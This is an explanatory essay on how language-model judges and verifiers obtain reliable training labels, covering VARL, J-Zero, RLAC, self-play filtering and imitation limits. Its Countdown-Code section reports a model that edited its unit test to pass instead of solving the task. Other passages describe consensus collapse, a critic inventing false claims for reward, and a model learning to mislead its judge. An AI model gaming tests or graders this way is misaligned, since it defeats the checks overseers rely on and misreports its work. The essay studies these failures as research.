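A discriminator's labels record only whether each example came from the real data or the generator, so they stay correct however well the generator fools it. There is no such record of which answers are good, so a language-model judge has to learn that from people, tests or another model. If it learns only from its own verdicts, it gains no new information about quality.

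### What retraining adds

Suppose that a referee gives an answer a probability D of being good (or of being real, if the referee is a discriminator). Training it on a label ℓ, which is 1 or 0, moves the log-odds of D in proportion to

$$\ell - D$$

For a discriminator, the average label for an example is p/(p + q), its share of real copies, so each update moves the score toward the optimum for the current generator. A judge that labels answers itself behaves differently. Here is what happens to a wrong answer that it scores at 0.6:

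| Where the label comes from | Average label | Average update |
|---|---|---|
| The truth | 0 | −0.6 |
| The judge's verdict, drawn at random with probability D | 0.6 | 0 |
| The judge's more likely verdict | 1 | +0.4 |

In the second row, the judge's average update is zero, though individual updates can still make it drift. In the third row, the judge becomes more confident in its mistake.

The general rule behind this is the data-processing inequality. If M is the truth about which answers are good, W is the judge's weights and V is a set of verdicts computed from those weights, then

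$$I(M;V) \le I(M;W)$$

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) explains what the rule allows. More processing can make the consequences of fixed data easier to reach, but only observation or independent verification can add to the data.

Retraining a GAN's discriminator reveals how the generator's latest output differs from real text, which is the information needed to update the generator next. Retraining doesn't keep revealing more about real text itself, because a GAN's dataset is fixed too.

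### What a model can still learn from itself

The inequality doesn't rule out self-improvement, because a model often fails to use information its weights contain. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time. The majority of 11 independent answers is correct 75% of the time, and training on the majority answer can make the model give it on the first attempt. If the model is correct only 40% of the time, the same procedure makes it worse.

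Some problems are also easier to write than to solve. A model can multiply two primes and get a factoring problem with a known answer. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, use this asymmetry to explain why self-play works at all. They agree that a loop with a fixed source creates no new information in the ordinary sense, but it can make existing information learnable. They measure this by finding the program P that gives the shortest total description of the data X, within limits on size and computing time:

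$$|P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{1}{P(X)}\right]$$

The length of the best program, |P|, measures learnable structure, and the second term measures what still looks like noise to a learner of that size. They conclude that self-play without outside sources is ultimately bounded, and that systems should look for new information when they reach the limits of what they have.

Experiments on factual questions suggest that correct labels sometimes add little. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) reports 814 training runs in which models with 7 to 8 billion parameters learned to answer from memory or abstain. A model trained with the answer key was no better at choosing which new questions to answer than the untrained model, sampled 32 times per question and made to abstain if the answers disagreed. The grader's knowledge corrected only about one answer per hundred questions.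 A model rewarded for matching the majority answer among its own samples from before training earned as much reward as one trained with the answer key.

Factual recall is a special case, since learning one capital city doesn't help with another. Correct labels should matter more where a model can learn a method from one answer and use it on other questions. Yue and Vance also found that a judge's mistakes about a whole category carry over to new questions. One judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about capitals of former states, and the model trained on its verdicts refused to answer 98% of new questions in that category. Overall accuracy and abstention rates didn't reveal the problem.

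### One judge, two sources of labels

The strategy game Freeciv allows a more direct test of where labels should come from. Players build an empire over many turns while the game displays a running score. A player who invests in growth may be behind now and win later. Liu, Che and colleagues (2026), in *Rome Wasn't Built in One Turn*, collected pairs of positions in which the one with the higher current score led to the lower final score. When they asked language models which position would turn out better, the models were right in only 26% to 34% of these pairs. Warning them that the score could mislead raised the frontier models' accuracy to only 32% to 38%. On ordinary pairs, they were right about 80% of the time, so they were probably relying on the current score.

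The researchers then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter judge on 10,800 pairs labeled by how games ended. For many positions, the game's built-in bots played several continuations to the end, and the average final score became the label. The researchers kept only pairs whose difference was more than twice its estimated error. This judge chose correctly in 77.5% of the misleading pairs. When they trained the same judge on a frontier model's preferences instead, it stayed below chance because it had learned the frontier model's mistake.

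The replays supplied information that none of the language models could provide by giving more verdicts. The replay labels are limited because a position that is good for Freeciv's bots may not be good for a stronger player, but they were still good enough to train on. With 80 turns left to play, an agent rewarded by the replay-trained judge gained 8.94 points from training, 77% more than one rewarded only with the final score.

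### The imitation ceiling

A GAN's generator does best by matching the data exactly, and that includes the data's mistakes.

Suppose 70% of the human solutions to a math problem are correct, and a generator has learned to solve it every time. The best discriminator gives correct solutions a score of 0.7/(0.7 + 1), or 0.41, and wrong solutions a score of 1, because only people write wrong ones. The generator can then raise its score by making mistakes, until 30% of its solutions are wrong. The feedback that protects diversity in a GAN thus also penalizes a generator for being better than its data. SPIN has the same limit, but the limit is higher in generative adversarial distillation and RARO because the reference is a stronger model or an expert.

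Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, worked out when imitation can beat its sources. If k experts contribute equally to the data for every question, a perfect imitator f̄ gives each answer its average probability across the experts. Its average reward R is then the average of theirs:

$$R(\bar f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \le \max_i R(f_i)$$

A model that imitates experts can't beat the best of them if it samples from the probabilities it learned, but it can if it samples at a low temperature. Suppose three students answer three questions and each gets a different one wrong. A model that imitates them gives the correct answer to each question with probability 2/3, so it averages 67%, as they do. If it always gives its most likely answer, it scores 100%. This works because the students make different mistakes; if they all missed the same question, the model would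 miss it too.

Zhang and colleagues confirmed the effect in chess. They trained small models on games by human players below a maximum rating. At a temperature close to zero, the models trained on players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 reached a rating of around 1,500. A model trained on players rated up to 1,500 didn't exceed its sources, which the researchers connect to less diversity in its data. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), Abreu, Zhang and colleagues call this kind of improvement skill denoising. They add two other ways a model can outperform its sources: skill selection, which involves choosing between sources with different expertise, and skill generalization, which involves going beyond what any single source demonstrates.

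If the discriminator trained on low-temperature samples, it would learn that the most common answers appear more often than in the data, and adversarial training would then work against the low temperature. Sampling at low temperature can therefore beat the data only outside adversarial training, for example after it has finished. Rewarding a generator for surpassing its data during training requires a signal from a source other than the discriminator.

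### Human examples plus a test

Damani and colleagues at MIT add such a signal to a discriminator in a method called VARL (Verifiable and Adversarial Reinforcement Learning). The generator's reward for an answer y is

$$R(y) = \mathbf{1}[y \text{ passes the test}] \cdot D(\phi(y))$$

where D is the discriminator's probability that a person wrote the answer, and φ selects the features of the answer that the discriminator receives. An answer that fails the test earns nothing, however human it looks. In the math example, the generator would no longer gain by making mistakes. The test removes the ceiling on correctness, while the discriminator still keeps the style close to the data.

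The average reward is the pass rate times the average discriminator score of the answers that pass. If 60% of a generator's bug fixes pass and those fixes score 0.4 on average, its average reward is 0.24. Rewriting every program from scratch might raise the pass rate to 80%, but if that lowered the average score to 0.2, the average reward would fall to 0.16.

The discriminator trains only on generated answers that passed the test, so it can't tell them from human answers by looking for failures and has to find other differences.

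The bug-fixing experiment shows that the discriminator's labels carry little information about correctness. The training data were 22,000 faulty Python programs with human corrections. Training on the unit tests alone gave accuracy similar to VARL's 65%, but the model rewrote whole programs despite being instructed not to. Training on the discriminator alone kept the edits small but didn't improve accuracy. If the discriminator had learned to recognize correct programs, training on its score should have improved accuracy. It could more easily learn that human edits are short, since this is visible in every example.

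For stories there is no automatic test, so Damani and colleagues used a language-model judge that compared each generated story with a human one. A different and stronger judge, GPT-5.5, did the final evaluation:

| | Training on the judge alone | VARL | Human stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against human stories | Slightly more than VARL | 22% (2% before training) | 50% by definition |
| Stories with an ominous tone | Over 50% | Closer to the human share | 10% |

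VARL's stories were also more varied. The discriminator had restored the feedback on overused features, though VARL won slightly less often. However, the "test" in this experiment could be wrong, so it protects less against reward hacking than unit tests do.

### A test that the model can edit

The third experiment used Countdown-Code, where the model could easily cheat on the test. The model combines three or four numbers to reach a target. It returns one file with its solution and another with the test, which it is supposed to leave unchanged. If it edits the test to accept any solution, it gets the full reward.

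Damani and colleagues started with a model fine-tuned on example solutions. When they trained it further on the test alone, it stopped doing the arithmetic and edited the test instead. Its hacking rate stayed above 96% at all three KL penalty settings they tried, including zero. With VARL the rate was 1%, and true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%.

Multiplying the two signals mattered here. Suppose that honest attempts succeed 20% of the time, and that the discriminator gives them a score of 0.5 but gives edited tests only 0.01:

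| Reward | Honest attempt, on average | Edited test |
|---|---|---|
| Test alone | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Test plus discriminator's score | 0.70 | 1.01 |
| Test times discriminator's score | 0.10 | 0.01 |

Honesty is advantageous only when the two signals are multiplied. In the real experiment too, adding the signals worked much less well than multiplying them, although the choice made little difference for bug fixing.

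The KL penalty failed, but its strongest weight was only 0.01. Even if only 1% of the starting model's answers had edited the test, a model that did so every time would incur a penalty of only 0.046, against a reward of 1. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a much heavier penalty would fail, though heavier penalties did limit the gains in the story experiment.

The examples in this experiment came from OpenAI's o4-mini, not from people, and 10% of them edited the test. VARL's rate was only 1%, so matching the examples can't fully explain it. An edited test always passes while an honest attempt often fails, so a generator that matched the examples closely should still gain from some cheating. The discriminator may have learned to recognize this generator's way of editing the test. Hacking became more common around step 30 and then almost disappeared, which fits the paper's explanation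 that a common trick is easy for the discriminator to detect. Damani and colleagues don't claim that the method will always prevent hacking. If most of the examples had edited the test, the discriminator would have rewarded the generator for doing the same.

### Choosing what the discriminator sees

The choice of features φ is another piece of outside information in VARL, because it determines which similarities to human writing the generator has to learn. When the discriminator read complete stories, it relied heavily on their length. The generator's stories then swung between long and short, and the judge's reward was lower. To fix this, VARL uses a language model to describe each story's plot, style and tone, and gives the discriminator only the description. For bug fixes and Countdown-Code, φ just removes the model's reasoning.

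Damani and colleagues also needed several standard GAN remedies. They trained the discriminator for 20 steps before the generator started and stopped updating it whenever its accuracy on the latest batch reached 80%. To prevent forgetting, they drew half of the discriminator's generated examples at random from everything the generator had written so far. They acknowledge that these measures reduced but didn't eliminate the instability of adversarial training.

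### Labels from how an answer came about

VARL needs both a test and examples, but J-Zero is for tasks with neither. After each round, Chu and colleagues retrain its Judge on pairs of answers whose order doesn't depend on the Judge's scores. In half of the pairs, the Solver's answer ranks above the Challenger's answer to the same task. They make the other half as follows:

1. The Challenger splits a task into three to five easier subtasks.
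2. The Solver answers each subtask.
3. The Challenger combines these answers into one.
4. The combined answer ranks above the one the Solver writes in a single attempt.

Pairs of the second kind give the Judge examples of answers better than the Solver's usual ones. Without them, the Judge might learn to recognize only the quality the Solver has already reached.

To check whether the higher-ranked answers really were better, Chu and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.8 to compare the answers in each pair, without giving it the labels. The table shows how often it agreed with the label, leaving out ties:

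| Answer ranked higher | First round | Later rounds |
|---|---|---|
| The Solver's, over the Challenger's | 87.9% | About 66% |
| The combined answer, over the Solver's single attempt | 21.1% | About 70–80% |

The combined answers won fewer than half of the comparisons until the fourth round, probably because the Solver wasn't yet reliable on the subtasks. Since the two kinds of pair were equally common, only about 55% of the first round's labels agreed with Claude. Claude's verdicts can also be wrong, but labels that were true by construction wouldn't depend on how good the Solver was.

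Training worked anyway. These are the average scores of a 4-billion-parameter model on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks graded by language models:

| Version | Checkable tasks | Open-ended tasks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44.9 | 9.6 | 27.2 |
| Frozen Judge | 52.7 | 16.4 | 34.5 |
| No combined answers | 53.2 | 18.7 | 36.0 |
| No Solver–Challenger pairs | 53.7 | 19.6 | 36.6 |
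| Full J-Zero | 54.4 | 20.8 | 37.6 |

The version with a frozen Judge improved about as much as the full system for the first three rounds, after which only the full system kept improving. Retraining the Judge added 1.7 points on checkable tasks and 4.4 on open-ended tasks. The gain on checkable tasks is good evidence of real progress, because a language model's preferences can't inflate it much. With Llama 3.2 3B as both Challenger and Solver, the whole method added only 1.1 points overall.

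J-Zero generates its tasks and answers inside the loop, but its Judge started as Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model already trained on a large collection of outside preferences. "Zero data" therefore describes only the loop. About 70% of the total improvement came without retraining the Judge. A Judge that started with no knowledge of human preferences might train the Solver so poorly that the Solver's answers wouldn't deserve to rank above the Challenger's.

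The Solver–Challenger pairs could also reinforce the Judge's mistakes indirectly. The labels don't use the Judge's scores, but those scores shape the Solver's answers. Suppose the Judge overrates answers with many headings. The Solver learns to add headings, while the Challenger, which never trains on answering, doesn't. The pairs then train the Judge to prefer answers with more headings.

There is some evidence that the Judge didn't learn to prefer polish. RM-Bench, a separate test for reward models, includes pairs in which the better answer has the plainer style. The Judge's accuracy on these pairs rose from 85.1% to 89.9% over the ten rounds, while its accuracy on pairs in which the better answer is more elaborate fell from 97.4% to 96.7%. A growing preference for polish should have had the opposite effect on both.

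### Filtering the questions

Every example given to a discriminator has a label, even if the example is meaningless, because the label records only whether it came from the training data or the generator. But a response can be labeled "correct" only if the question has an answer. When a model writes its own questions, making sure they have answers is a separate problem, and Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) found in *Survive or Collapse* that it can matter more than the reward.

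In the main experiment, a Challenger writes a short Python program and an input, and a Solver predicts what the program will print. A filter runs each program twice and admits it to the training data only if it works and prints the same thing both times. Each of the Solver's 16 answers is rewarded either for truth, meaning that it matches the program's actual output, or for consensus, meaning the share of the 16 answers that agree with it. The Challenger gets a higher reward when the Solver's answers are wrong, judged against either the actual output or the output the Challenger claimed.

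They repeated the experiment with a toy language for integer arithmetic, in which each expression gives the same result on every run. Before training, accuracy was about 0.14 on Python and 0.53 on the toy language.

| Challenger's reference | Solver's reward | Filter | Python | Toy language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual output | Truth | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Actual output | Consensus | On | 0.67 | 0.63 |
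| Its own claim | Consensus | On | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Actual output | Truth | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Its own claim | Truth | Off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Actual output | Consensus | Off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Its own claim | Consensus | Off | 0.007 | 0.18 |

With the filter on, consensus did nearly as well as ground truth, but without it every Python run collapsed. The consensus runs failed because the easiest way to earn reward was to give the same answer every time, whether or not it was right. Ambiguous programs made this easier, so bad questions earned more reward than good ones.

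Without the filter, the Challenger learned to write programs whose output depends on things like the arbitrary order in which Python prints a set. The "actual output" of such a program is whatever one run happened to print, and no Solver could predict it reliably. These programs had no correct labels, so the failure of the truth reward doesn't show that correct labels are unimportant. In the toy language, where every accepted expression has exactly one value, Solvers rewarded with the truth stayed close to where they started even without the filter.

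Pu and colleagues also varied how strict the filter was, using consensus as the Solver's reward. Accuracy was 0.674 when the filter let no failing programs through, 0.668 when it let 5% of them through, 0.651 at 20% and 0.004 at 40%. In the training data, the gap between the Solver's reward and its true accuracy had already grown from 0.16 to 0.44 at 5%. The safe level is uncertain, since in another run a 5% leak that began after 150 steps left accuracy at 0.48 by step 500, compared with 0.69 for the strict filter.

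The filter checks only whether a program works and gives a stable output. This was enough here partly because a capable model's most common prediction for a short program is a reasonable guide to the truth. Clean questions don't make every self-generated reward safe. Zhou's self-play on math, described earlier, started with questions that all had correct answers, and the model still learned to mislead its judge. Consensus is harder to exploit than a judge's opinion as long as the model is usually right, but on harder questions it would reward the most common mistake.

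The filter doesn't keep the Challenger inventive either. Late in training, fewer than 1% of its proposals entered the training data, and progress stalled once the Solver had exhausted the stored questions. Pu and colleagues suggest occasionally adding outside tasks.

### Checking what a critic claims

Long answers are hard to grade even when the questions are good. A biography may contain 30 factual claims, and a program may have to handle endless possible inputs. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a critic to find the point where an answer is most likely to be wrong, then checks only that point.

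Let R(a, c) be 1 if answer a meets requirement c and 0 if it doesn't. The answer is fully correct only if it meets every requirement in the set C, which is the same as saying that its worst result is 1:

$$\prod_{c\in C} R(a,c) = \min_{c\in C} R(a,c)$$

The critic tries to find the requirement that gives this minimum. It names a possible fault, and an outside validator checks whether the fault is real. If it is, the critic gains and the generator loses. If not, the generator gains and the critic loses. Both models train with DPO on the results.

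As in a GAN, the critic keeps adapting to the generator's current weaknesses, but its verdicts are never used as labels. When the critic flags a correct statement as an error, the critic is marked wrong, whereas a self-rewarding judge that made the same mistake would have trained the generator to avoid the statement.

For biographies, the validator first checks that the claim appears in the sentence the critic cited, then looks it up in Wikipedia. Without the first check, the critic could earn reward by inventing a false statement and attributing it to the generator. In one example, the untrained critic wrongly denied that a scholar was prominent and based in the United States. After training, it found that a prayer service she had led took place in a church hall, not in a mosque as the biography stated.

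These are the results for eight-sentence biographies by Qwen3 8B:

| Training | Correct claims | Wrong claims | Share correct | Claims checked in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 12.0 | 0.653 | – |
| Frozen reward model | 23.3 | 8.9 | 0.723 | – |
| Checking every claim | 25.1 | 3.8 | 0.867 | 438,949 |
| RLAC | 24.3 | 3.0 | 0.889 | 76,800 |

RLAC did about as well as checking everything, with less than a fifth as many checks. The same automatic fact-checker supplied both the training labels and the final scores, so the scores could reflect checker mistakes that the models had learned to exploit.

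Wu and colleagues then tested which parts of the method mattered, using the 4-billion-parameter version of the model:

| Version | Correct claims | Wrong claims | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.6 | 12.1 | 0.619 |
| Validator replaced by random labels | 19.8 | 12.8 | 0.607 |
| Frozen critic | 17.8 | 3.8 | 0.825 |
| Full RLAC | 21.6 | 4.8 | 0.817 |

With random labels, the critic and the generator still competed and trained, but the biographies became slightly less accurate. The adversarial game did not improve accuracy without a source of truth. Freezing the critic did much less damage and gave the highest share of correct claims, though partly because the biographies contained fewer claims.

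Unlike a GAN, RLAC has to run a validator to get each label, so the labels are only as good as the validator. This is clearest in its programming experiment, where the critic proposes an input on which it expects a program to fail. The validator needs the correct output for that input, which the dataset doesn't contain. It therefore runs a reference solution written by another language model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, and compares the outputs. Wu and colleagues kept only reference solutions that passed the dataset's existing tests, but GPT-4o wrote those tests and they contain errors.

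Even so, average accuracy on a set of programming benchmarks rose from 55.1% to 56.6%. Training directly on the dataset's tests reached 55.9%, with about ten times as many problems. When GPT-4o wrote the reference solutions instead, the average was 56.5%, so the gain didn't depend on the generator and the reference being from the same model family. But a reference solution can pass every existing test and still fail on the unusual inputs that a good critic looks for. On those inputs, the validator would mark a correct program as wrong and reward the critic for a fault that doesn't exist.
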